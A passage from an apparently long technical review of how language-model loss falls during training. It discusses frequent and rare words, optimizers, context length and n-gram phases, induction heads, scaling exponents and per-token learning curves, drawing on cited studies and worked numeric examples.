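The most likely reason is that Kim first computes a mean for each word and then averages the 2,500 means, so every word has equal weight. Suppose "the" occurs 90 times with a loss of 1 nat and "harbour" occurs 10 times with a loss of 6 nats. The mean over the 100 occurrences is 1.5 nats, but the mean over the two words is 3.5 nats. In Kim's average, "the" and "of" have the same weight as the two least common words on the list, which are much harder to predict.

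The means may instead include every occurrence. In that case, the frequent words' share of the tokens would equal their contribution divided by their mean, which is 46% or 47% for all three Pythia models. A share this low is possible because Paloma contains a lot of computer code, and because punctuation and pieces of words also count as tokens. Many of these are easy to predict, which would pull the overall average below the mean for frequent words. But the same calculation for FineWeb-Edu gives roughly 60%, whereas Kim's count was 74%. The difference may arise because one figure is a share of words and the other a share of tokens.

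How the fall in loss divides between frequent and rare words doesn't depend on which reading is right. The Pythia models use the same tokenizer and are tested on the same text, so the count used to divide the total losses cancels out. The calculation requires only that the shares and the averages come from the same totals, as Kim's definitions imply.

### What larger models gain on rare words

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) investigated why small language models match human readers better than large ones do. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict, so psychologists compare reading times with a model's surprisal, which is its loss on the word.

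In one study, words from four existing sets of reading times for English texts, including newspaper editorials and an Agatha Christie novel, were sorted into five equal groups by frequency. Their surprisal was computed with models of up to 66 billion parameters from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families. The larger models' advantage in predicting words was greatest for the rarest fifth. Among the Pythia models, the gap between small and large models appeared only after about the first thousand training steps, and by the end of training it was steadily larger for rarer words. The large models had become much better than people at predicting rare words, so their surprisal no longer reflected how slowly people read those words.

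This is compatible with most of the improvement coming from frequent words. Suppose words are sorted from most common to rarest and split into five groups, each making up a fifth of the text. A larger model lowers the loss on these groups by 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 nats. The rarest group improves most per occurrence and accounts for 40% of the total reduction, while the other four together account for 60%. Kim's 2,500 words cover about three quarters of ordinary prose, so they fall almost entirely within those four groups.

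Converting the OLMo-2 figures into gains per occurrence requires assuming how much of the test text the frequent words cover. If they make up 75% of it, as they do in most prose, they gained 0.13/0.75 = 0.18 nats per occurrence and everything else gained 0.10/0.25 = 0.39, which agrees with Oh and colleagues. If they make up only half, they gained more than everything else, 0.26 nats against 0.20. Even that might not contradict Oh and colleagues, who measured whole words in prose, because "everything else" would include a lot of punctuation and code.

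#### Words at the far end of the list

Another of Kim's tests does appear to conflict with these findings. Kim compared the 2,500 most common words with the 10,000 least common in a list of 333,333 words from a trillion-word collection made by Google.

| Models compared | Fall in loss on the 2,500 most common words (nats) | Fall in loss on the 10,000 least common words (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.46 | 0.06 |
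| OLMo-2, 1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Here loss fell five to eight times as much on common words as on rare ones. But the definitions of a rare word in the two papers are very different. In the Zipf example, the rarest fifth of a text begins near rank 5,100. Kim's rare words all rank below 323,000, and the least common of them occur about once in 100 million words. Paloma's validation text has about 60 million tokens, so many of these words would not appear in it. The averages for rare words therefore come from few occurrences, and the falls of 0.06 and 0.08 nats are uncertain.

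If the small gains are real, they fit the finding of Magnusson and colleagues that the smaller model often does better on the rarest types. A larger model may gain most per occurrence on words that are uncommon but still appear often enough in training for it to learn where they fit. Hang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted tokens by difficulty, with the gain peaking at tokens easier than the very hardest, many of which were noise. These results don't measure how well models recall rare facts, since a common word like "Paris" can complete an obscure fact.

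#### Surprisal and frequency drift apart

More recent evidence also suggests that larger models depend less on plain word frequency. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured the surprisal of 15,155 metaphorically used words in eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The rank correlation between surprisal and rarity, which would be 1 if both ranked the words in the same order, fell as the models grew. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, depending on the model and the source of the frequency counts.

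For the smallest model, the correlation reached 0.95 early in training, when the model had learned little besides how common each word is. It later settled at about 0.60 as context began to matter more.

This supports Oh and colleagues only indirectly. If a larger model lowered the loss on every word by the same proportion, the ranking of words by loss would stay the same, and so would the rank correlation. A falling correlation means the ranking has changed, with some rare words becoming easier to predict than more common ones. It doesn't measure how much of the fall in average loss comes from those words. Momen and Zarrieß also gave the models only one sentence of context for each word, so a large model had less context to use than it would in a full document.

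### How the training method divides the loss

How the loss reduction is divided between frequent and rare words also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the average loss responds to a small change in that parameter. A parameter that matters only for a rare word has little effect on the average loss, so gradient descent changes it slowly.

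Kunstner and colleagues show the problem in a toy example. Each word *k* has one parameter *w*, which should be zero, and an error of ½*w*². The total loss weights each word's error by the word's frequency π. A step of gradient descent with step size α then multiplies *w* by 1 − απ. Training becomes unstable on the most common word if α is much larger than 1 divided by that word's frequency. When α equals 1 divided by that frequency, the most common word's parameter reaches zero in a single step.

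If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, each step multiplies the parameter of the *k*th most frequent word by 1 − 1/*k*. After 100 steps, the parameter is at 37% of its starting value for the word ranked 100 and at 96% for the word ranked 2,500.

Adam, the optimizer used to train most large language models, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Rare words have small gradients, but this division largely compensates, so their parameters can move about as fast as those of common words.

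Kunstner and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the token types by frequency and divided them into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced the loss on all ten.

To check that word frequency was responsible for Adam's advantage over gradient descent, Kunstner et al. built an image-recognition task with a similar imbalance between common and rare classes. Half the images showed the ten handwritten digits, with about 5,000 examples of each, and the other half belonged to about 10,000 artificial classes with five examples each. Gradient descent learned the digits and almost nothing else, while Adam learned both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent.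 Kunstner et al. do not claim that frequency is the only reason Adam works better on language.

With gradient descent, most of the early fall in loss would come from common words, whatever the model's size. Kim's models were trained with a version of Adam, so the results may not carry over to an optimizer that treats rare words differently.

Kunstner and colleagues count fewer words as frequent than Kim does, so their claim that most samples come from infrequent words is compatible with Kim's finding that 2,500 words make up three quarters of the text. In the Zipf example, words are sorted by frequency into ten groups that cover equal shares of the text. The first group contains only the top one or two words, and the first five together contain fewer than 170. The sixth group runs from there to about rank 520. Its words are rare compared with "the", and gradient descent learns them slowly,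 but they are all among Kim's frequent words.

Weight decay, a common addition to the optimizer, makes rare words harder to learn. At every step it shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero, which helps keep training stable. The update to a token's input vector can offset this shrinking when the token appears in a batch, but a rare token is absent from most batches, and in those its vector only shrinks. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) found in *The Fair Language Model Paradox* that stronger weight decay raises the loss most on rare tokens, an increase largely hidden in the average loss.

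Kim used the same weight decay, 0.1, at all four vocabulary sizes. A larger vocabulary contains more tokens that rarely appear in a batch, so weight decay may have caused part of the rise in loss on rare words. Repeating the experiment with weaker decay would show how much.

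## Short and long context

In the Zipf example, a model that used only word frequencies would have an average loss of about 7.6 nats per word, while Kim's small language models reached about 3.2 nats per token. The comparison is rough because words and tokens are different units, but most of the gap comes from context. A prediction may depend on only the previous word or on a name from several pages back, so the loss can also be broken down by grouping predictions by how much preceding text they need.

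### Entropy given the last *n* tokens

The conditional entropy *H*ₙ is the average loss of an ideal predictor that sees only the last *n* tokens:

*H*ₙ = average of −ln P(next token | last *n* tokens).

*H*₀ depends only on token frequencies. An ideal predictor could always ignore extra context, so *H*ₙ never rises as *n* grows. It falls towards a limit, *H*∞, the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees all the preceding text.

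Suppose a text consists of the sentences "Anna drinks tea" and "Ben drinks coffee", repeated in random order, equally often and without punctuation. The table gives an ideal predictor's loss in nats on each kind of word.

| Context available | "drinks" | "tea" or "coffee" | "Anna" or "Ben" | Average (*H*ₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Last word | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
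| Last two words | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Three or more words | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The first word of context lowers the average loss by 1.10 nats, and the second lowers it by another 0.23. Predicting "drinks" takes one word of context, and predicting "tea" takes two. A third word doesn't help, because the choice between Anna and Ben is random.

One can measure a real model's mean loss at each position in a text. The loss on a token with *n* tokens before it is, on average, at least *H*ₙ, and the model's overall loss is the mean over all positions. But position indicates only indirectly how much context a model needs to predict a token, since the 500th token of a document may depend only on the 499th.

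Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a text. His results suggested that extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the measurement with language models and found that in many kinds of text the loss kept falling as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters (several printed pages). Their sources included BBC news articles with known publication dates, so they could test models on text too recent to have been in the training data.

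### From word frequencies to phrases

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and an *n*-gram model predicts the last of them from the others. A unigram model uses token frequencies alone, a bigram model uses one preceding token, and a 5-gram model uses four. Language models resemble each of these in turn as they train.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared over 1,400 language model checkpoints with *n*-gram models built from the same training data. The language models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included transformers, the standard design for large language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers measured how closely each language model's log probabilities for about 78,000 words in sentences from the web matched those of *n*-gram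 models up to five words long.

Early in training, the language models' predictions agreed most closely with plain word frequencies. Agreement with bigrams peaked next, then trigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As agreement with the longer *n*-grams rose, agreement with the shorter ones fell. The order was the same in all three designs. Small models' predictions eventually agreed with 5-grams about as well as large models' did, but they stayed closer to the shorter *n*-grams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to move beyond them.

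They also tried to predict each word's log probability from its frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. Together, these explained the most variation early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, when word frequency dominated and the models had learned little else. The share explained then dropped, most of all in the largest Pythia models, where it settled a little above 50%. By then these models had begun to outperform the smaller ones on standard tests.

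The choice of test words favours short contexts. Each word was a single token in a sentence with no capitalized words after the first, which excludes most names, and the models could not use earlier sentences. Agreement with 5-grams also doesn't prove that a model stores phrase counts, because any two good predictors of the same text will agree on many words. The phases are good evidence about the order in which models start using contexts of different lengths, but they don't measure how much each length contributes to the fall in loss.

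### Why training lingers on short contexts

Michaelov and colleagues counted *n*-grams across a whole training corpus. A model can also learn *n*-grams from the text in its context. Given the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, a simple program can guess the next letter by finding earlier places that match the most recent letters and counting what followed them.

| Program | Letters it matches | Prediction |
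|---|---|---|
| Unigram | None | A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7 |
| Bigram | A | B 2/3, C 1/3 |
| Trigram | B A | C 1 |

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, 2025) trained a small transformer on artificial sequences of this kind. Each sequence had 32 tokens drawn from five symbols, with the probability of each symbol given the previous two set by a random table. Every sequence used a new table, so the model could not memorize the probabilities and had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

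The loss fell in sudden steps with long flat stretches between them. In a similar run on 4-grams, the flat stretches matched the losses of the unigram, bigram and trigram programs. A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. In the trigram model, both heads in the first layer initially spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Later both concentrated on the previous token, and finally one switched to the token before that.

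Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient is close to zero at the shorter *n*-gram solutions, which slows training there. Suppose B follows A 90% of the time when the token before A is C, and 10% of the time when it is D, and the two cases are equally common. A bigram model can't tell them apart and gives B a probability of 50%. Raising that probability slightly would lower the loss in the first case and raise it equally in the second, so the two effects cancel.

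To do better, the model needs one part that retrieves the earlier token and another that uses it. While both parts are inactive, a small change to either one alone doesn't change the predictions, so the gradient for each is zero. Random variation between training batches, or the curvature of the loss, eventually moves the model away from this point, and the loss then drops quickly.

The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer, and the gradient vanishes completely only when the sequences are infinitely long and some parameters are infinitely large. Natural text also contains many patterns of different lengths and strengths. A large model probably learns them at different times, which would smooth out most of the steps in its average loss.

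### Induction heads

One step is large enough to show up in the average loss of real language models. It coincides with the appearance of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again:

1. An attention head in an earlier layer has already stored, at every position, which token came just before it.
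2. The induction head finds a position where the stored token is "Mrs". This is the start of "Dursley".
3. It copies the token at that position and raises its probability of coming next.

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred together in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly within the first few billion tokens. The loss curve had a visible bump at the same point.

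The researchers compared predictions before and after the bump on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Most of the changes were on repeated text. "The Dursleys" takes four tokens, and the loss on the last of them, "leys", dropped sharply because the name had already appeared. The loss rose on "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley". An induction head therefore improves some predictions and worsens others, and its effect on the average loss is the net of these changes.

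#### Early and late positions

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models use context by subtracting the mean loss on the 500th token of a text from the mean loss on the 50th. The gap was less than 0.15 nats before the bump and about 0.4 nats after it. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, as a geometric average.

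The gap then stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was nearly the same in tiny models and in the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models had a lower loss at every position, but most of their advantage had appeared by the tenth token. For example, with invented numbers, a small model's loss might fall from 3.4 nats at position 50 to 3.0 at position 500, and a large model's from 2.6 to 2.2, so the large model is better by 0.8 nats at both positions.

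Larger models in this comparison did not improve mainly by getting more out of the text between positions 50 and 500. The researchers suggest this may be because a large model knows more about the world and needs less information from the text. The equal gap may also be harder for the large model to achieve. It starts from a lower loss, so the easy gains may already be gone, and a further reduction of 0.4 nats could require more sophisticated use of context.

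#### How much induction heads account for

Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small transformers made only of attention layers, which eliminated almost all of the gap in loss between early and late positions. In another experiment, they changed the architecture so that one-layer models, which normally never form induction heads, could form them. These models then showed the same sudden improvement. The researchers had no removal experiments for their largest models, and they describe their evidence there as correlational, since other mechanisms that combine several layers could form at the same time.

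Later experiments give mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their predictions on artificial sequences fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and tested how well they completed copied sequences. In three of the models, this had a clearly larger effect than removing a random head, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or insignificant. Removing the same layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, did at least as much damage as removing the induction head.

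Removing one head is a weaker test than removing all of them, because other heads may do the same job. But both experiments used artificial sequences in which copying is most of the task, so they show that induction heads matter for copying, but not how much of the loss reduction on ordinary text depends on them.

### A scaling exponent from the statistics of text

If models learn to use longer contexts as they see more data, how fast loss falls might follow from the text itself. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) developed a theory based on this idea that uses two measurements of the text to predict how fast loss falls as the training set grows.

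The first measurement is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. The theory assumes a power law:

*H*ₙ − *H*∞ ∝ *n*^(−γ).

A larger γ means the benefit of context arrives sooner. Since counting fails for long contexts, the researchers trained models on increasing amounts of text and tracked the loss at each position as it approached a limit. They estimated γ from the early positions, where the loss had settled. Different model designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ depends mainly on the text.

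The second measurement is how strongly tokens at a distance *n* are related. For each pair of token types, one takes the probability of finding them *n* positions apart and subtracts the probability expected if they were independent. This gives a large table of numbers, and its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it. This strength also falls roughly as a power of distance:

correlation strength ∝ *n*^(−β).

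#### How data size sets the usable context

A model can learn from a relationship only if its training data is large enough to distinguish that relationship from chance. Suppose two words would occur 20 positions apart in 0.9% of cases by chance, but actually do in 1.0%. Random variation is about 0.3 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 cases, which hides the difference, but only about 0.03 points in a sample of 100,000, which is small enough to reveal it.

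In general, random variation shrinks as 1/√*P*, where *P* is the number of training tokens. The longest usable context, *n*\*, is the distance at which the correlation is just as strong as this variation. Setting *n*^(−β) proportional to 1/√*P* gives

*n*\* ∝ *P*^(1/(2β)).

The model then predicts about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last *n*\* tokens. Putting *n*\* into the formula for entropy gives the scaling law:

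loss − *H*∞ ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. Doubling the training data therefore multiplies the usable context by about 1.48, which multiplies the reducible loss by 0.88.

The last step assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well. If it learned this more slowly than its reach grew, this learning would set the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the assumption on TinyStories, using predictions from up to 12 tokens of context. Once there was plenty of data for these short contexts, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall scaling law, as the theory requires.

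#### Comparison with trained models

The researchers trained transformers from scratch on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They made the models large enough that the amount of data was the main limit on performance.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
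| Predicted scaling exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured on the five smallest training sets (95% interval) | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured on all training sets fitted (95% interval) | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

The predictions, which were not fitted to the scaling curves, agree well with the results for smaller training sets. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger training sets, until it barely overlaps the predicted range. The researchers expect the theory to fail when the usable context approaches the longest context the model allows. The curve would also flatten as the loss approached its minimum, and these fits don't subtract that minimum from the loss.

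The WikiText result is a weaker test because the predicted range is wide. Its central value of γ comes from the only three positions where the loss had clearly settled.

A second test uses the loss curve for each context length. According to the theory, the curve for context length *n* falls as more of that context becomes usable and levels off once *P* is large compared with *n*^(2β). Its height should shrink as *n*^(−γ). After rescaling by both factors, the curves for many context lengths fell onto nearly a single line for both datasets. This is stronger evidence than one matching exponent, because it tests the proposed mechanism at every length. The one exception was models based on the newer Llama design, whose curves on TinyStories lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

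#### How far the theory reaches

The theory covers only the effect of more data, not the effect of a larger model trained on the same data. Most of the comparisons between Pythia models in earlier sections are of the second kind. The experiments are also small. Even with the most data, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while the largest current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of over 100,000.

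With β at 0.94, the formula implies that a thousand times more data would make the usable context about 40 times longer. Extending the formula that far would be risky, because the correlations in WikiText stop following the same power law beyond about 32 tokens. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a different theory and also concludes that the size of the training set determines the best context length.

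The theory doesn't necessarily conflict with Olsson and colleagues' finding that better models gained no more than others between positions 50 and 500. They compared models of different sizes, each trained on billions of tokens, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of data at a much smaller scale. Most of the growth in usable context that Cagnetta and colleagues measured was also within the first 50 tokens, before the range in Olsson and colleagues' comparison.

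### Copying and structure

If loss falls partly because models use context better, memorized facts can't explain the whole drop. But using context doesn't always require much understanding of the text. A model can predict the rest of a repeated name by copying it from earlier in the text, while it may need to follow an argument to predict the conclusion.

The statistics in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory don't separate these cases, since recurring words and subject-verb agreement both make distant tokens correlated. The long decline in entropy that Scheibner and colleagues found doesn't separate them either. A passage several pages back might help predict the next token because it contains the exact phrase that comes next, or because it establishes the topic and the writer's style.

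*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) proposes that this decline occurs because a reader becomes more certain of each text's own effective grammar, the set of rules for how it is put together, as the text goes on. The theory matches the slow fall in loss at long contexts for four models with up to 8 billion parameters. However, it assumes that uncertainty about the grammar dominates at these lengths, so the match doesn't rule out copying as an explanation.

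Copying could affect a large part of ordinary text. For an experiment on what models learn without it, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) identified every token in a training set that a model could have predicted by matching an earlier passage in the same context and copying what followed. These made up 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens, or 31.7%. Their share of the loss reduction could be much smaller, because many would be easy to predict anyway, such as "the" after "of", and a model may not know which of several earlier passages to copy. It could also be much larger, since a repeated surname can have a very high loss the first time and almost none the second.

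Even copying involves a general rule. An induction head can repeat a name that wasn't in the training data, so the gain on a repeated name differs from the gain on a memorized fact. Some heads also match more than exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head in their 13-billion-parameter model that helped with translation between English, French and German by attending to the corresponding word in another language. Another head handled invented lists in which a month paired with an animal had one label and a colour paired with a fruit had another. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category, even though the words were often different.

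*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separated two kinds of copying by removing attention heads. Token-level induction heads repeat exact tokens and are essential for copying nonsense. Concept-level induction heads copy whole words and their meanings, and also support word-by-word translation. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Either route can therefore make a repeated phrase in a test text easier to predict, and the loss on its tokens is the same whichever route the model uses.

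## When each token is learned during training

Models learn to use short contexts before long ones, so the loss on tokens that depend on longer contexts should fall later. To measure this, researchers save copies of a model throughout training and record each copy's loss on the same held-out tokens. *Rho-1* did this for a model that had already been trained on a great deal of text. Other researchers have tracked the loss on each token from near the start of training, in models of different sizes and in repeated runs of one model.

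### Large and small models compared

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared six of Meta's OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They computed each token's perplexity (1 divided by its probability) at every checkpoint and fitted a straight line to the values. A token counted as rising or falling if the slope was statistically significant. It counted as stagnant if it had no significant trend and its perplexity began and ended within 5% of its average, or about 0.05 nats of loss. About 40% of tokens fitted none of these three classes because their perplexity fluctuated too much.

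The stagnant tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners such as "the", and punctuation. When the researchers started the trend line later in training, the share of stagnant tokens grew and the shares of rising and falling tokens shrank. They take this to mean that the model had finished learning more and more tokens. But a line that starts later also covers fewer checkpoints, which makes a real trend less likely to reach significance and may explain part of the growth.

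Comparing models of different sizes avoids this problem. Tokens that had stopped improving in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of training had also stopped improving in the larger models, while tokens that had stopped improving in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in the smaller ones. The tokens that had stopped improving in the large models therefore included nearly all of those that had stopped improving in the small models, plus others.

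Some tokens became harder to predict during training. Xia and colleagues selected tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that, in larger models, the perplexity of the same tokens first rose and then fell. Since they selected the tokens using only the smaller model, the selection can't have produced the later fall in the larger ones. They could not find anything these tokens had in common.

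When each group of tokens was plotted against the model's overall perplexity instead of computing power, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped. A large model early in training and a small model late in training made similar predictions if their average losses were equal. If this holds generally, the tokens that account for a fall from, say, 3.0 to 2.8 nats are much the same whether the fall came from more parameters or more training.

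The overlap is between averages over groups of tokens, which can hide differences on single tokens. All the OPT models were also trained on the same text. Two models trained on different mixtures could reach the same average loss but have quite different losses on code and on novels.

#### Text that small models prefer

Xia and colleagues also looked for text that becomes less probable as models grow. They didn't find any by replacing tokens with random ones. Even when every token was random, larger models had lower perplexity, perhaps because they adapt better to whatever the context contains. Larger models also gave higher probability to both right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

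The researchers then generated text by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model and choosing among the tokens for which the difference was positive. The text was grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great", where "Fortunately" leads readers to expect good news. Every model at first assigned rising probability to such text. The smallest model's probability then stayed high, while the larger models' probabilities later fell.

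Xia and colleagues conclude that small models already handle grammar well and that larger ones mainly add other kinds of knowledge. Their results give some support for this. The method produces text that the small model assigns too much probability to, so the text should have been ungrammatical if grammar were that model's main weakness, and it wasn't. But they judged the text by reading examples, and text that exaggerates the difference between two models doesn't measure how much each kind of knowledge contributes to the loss on ordinary writing.

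### Five runs of the same model

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, with different random starting values and text order, because a single run can't show whether a jump in one token's loss is due to chance. Each run covered 33 billion tokens, or about six passes through 5.1 billion tokens of web text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and tracked a million tokens from text not used in training.

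They described each token's curve with five measures. Surprisal is the loss in bits, and the smoothed curve consists of up to 25 straight segments fitted to the token's curve.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Final surprisal | Mean surprisal over the last quarter of training |
| Variability within a run | Standard deviation of surprisal over the last quarter |
| Age of acquisition | Step at which the smoothed curve first gets halfway from chance to its own minimum |
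| Forgettability | Sum of all the rises along the smoothed curve |
| Variability across runs | Mean squared distance between the smoothed curves of different runs |

Each token's curve was similar across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Many sudden rises and drops also happened at about the same step in all five runs.

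The runs read the text in different orders, so a drop that they share can't be due to a particular batch. The mixture of text also stayed the same throughout, so the drop can't be due to a change in the data. Chang and colleagues conclude that something about the state of the model must have made the token learnable at that point and not before, which suggests that some abilities depend on earlier ones. In Varre and colleagues' small transformers, for example, one part of the network could not use an earlier token until another part had begun to retrieve it. However, the runs also shared a training schedule, and a change in the size of the training steps could set off similar changes in all five.

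#### How early "acquisition" is

A token can reach its age of acquisition long before the model has learned where the token belongs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that guesses evenly has a surprisal of 15.6 bits. If a token's surprisal eventually falls to 3.6 bits, its age of acquisition is when it crosses the halfway point of 9.6 bits, where the model gives the token a probability of only about 1 in 780. A word that makes up 0.2% of the text passes this mark as soon as the model has learned word frequencies.

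Some tokens seem to have an early age of acquisition because the model never learns them. Chang and colleagues found 122 tokens that were in both the earliest 1% by age of acquisition and the least likely 1% under a 5-gram model. On 96% of them, the language model never improved on chance by more than 5%. A curve that hardly falls can reach half of its total improvement almost immediately.

Frequent tokens reached lower final surprisal, were learned earlier, and had more stable learning curves. Longer contexts were associated with lower final surprisal but later and less stable learning. This effect was small, and no context was longer than 128 tokens. Nouns ended with lower surprisal than verbs and adjectives but took longer to learn. The runs passed through the same sequence of *n*-gram phases that Michaelov and colleagues found in much larger models.

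#### Forgetting

The loss on a token can rise because the model has improved. Early in training, a model may give "the" a probability of 5% everywhere, including after "Mrs". Once it learns that "the" almost never follows "Mrs", its loss rises on the rare typing errors where it does. Chang and colleagues point out that this kind of "forgetting" can bring the model's probabilities closer to those of real text.

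On other tokens, models do lose ability and then recover it. Chang and colleagues looked at tokens in the top 5% for forgettability but the lowest 5% for final surprisal. On 92% of these, surprisal rose by more than 2.5 bits, which cuts the probability of the correct token to less than a fifth of its earlier value, and later fell again. Only 269 tokens were in both groups, compared with about 2,500 in a million if forgettability and final surprisal were unrelated, so well-predicted tokens are seldom this forgettable.

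Forgetting was most common for tokens that were unlikely given the few words before them. Token frequency accounted for 8.3% of the variation in forgettability, and 5-gram probability accounted for another 14.9%. The other features tested added far less, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

### Gains that cancel out

If many tokens get worse while others improve, the fall in average loss is a small difference between two large quantities. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of the change cancels. They trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and compared each token's loss at step *t* with its loss at step 2*t*. Their measure of cancellation is

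*D* = 1 − |sum of the changes| ÷ sum of the sizes of the changes.

*D* is 0 when every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 when the rises exactly offset the falls.

The average loss began to fall much more slowly after roughly 5,000 steps. Around that time *D*, the fraction of token-level loss changes that cancel out, rose from 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of a token's change fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. The change in average loss equals this size multiplied by (1 − *D*), so it shrank from 0.375 to 0.025. Greater cancellation contributed a factor of 10 to this fifteenfold slowdown, and smaller changes contributed a factor of 1.5.

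At *D* = 0.95, every 100 nats of change consist of 52.5 nats of falls and 47.5 nats of rises, for a net fall of 5 nats. The tokens that improved fell by more than ten times the net reduction, so a list of the tokens that improved most would be a poor guide to what lowers the loss unless it also accounted for the tokens that got worse.

Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to conflict between tokens, in which changing the parameters to improve one set of predictions harms another. They also measured how each token's loss would respond to small parameter changes, and found that these responses became more opposed at the same time as the slowdown. This evidence is less independent than it looks, because the responses of individual tokens must cancel exactly wherever no small change can lower the average loss, regardless of how training reached that point.

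Random fluctuation would also raise *D*. If every token's loss fluctuated randomly by about 0.5 nats, with a slight downward drift, *D* could reach 0.95 without any lasting conflict. The repeatable rises in the five runs suggest that some of the increases are systematic, but they don't show how many.

### A single step for each token

Average loss can fall smoothly whether the model learns individual tokens suddenly or gradually. For example, 1,000 tokens could have an average loss of 1/√*t* after *t* units of training in either of two ways. In the first, each token's loss stays at 1 until the model learns that token, then drops straight to 0. After 100 units, 100 tokens are still at 1 and the other 900 are at 0. In the second, every token's loss is itself 1/√*t*, so after 100 units all of them are at 0.1.

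They differ on which tokens lower the loss. Between 100 and 121 units, the average falls by about 0.009. In the first case, nine tokens account for the whole reduction, while in the second, each token accounts for a thousandth of it.

Wang and colleagues argue that real training is much closer to the first case. Using a fixed validation set, they studied the effects of longer training, more data and larger models.

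| What changed | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Main runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion | 60 |

The largest model and the longest training run were in separate experiments. The 6-billion-parameter models were trained on only 10 billion tokens, far fewer than developers would normally use for a model of that size.

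#### The sigmoid and its pulse

To each token's losses, Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here runs downhill from one level to another:

loss at *a* = final level + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(*a* − τ))], where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The variable *a* is the training step, the amount of data or the model size. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop in a token's loss, Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is its sharpness. A negative Δ means that the token's loss rises.

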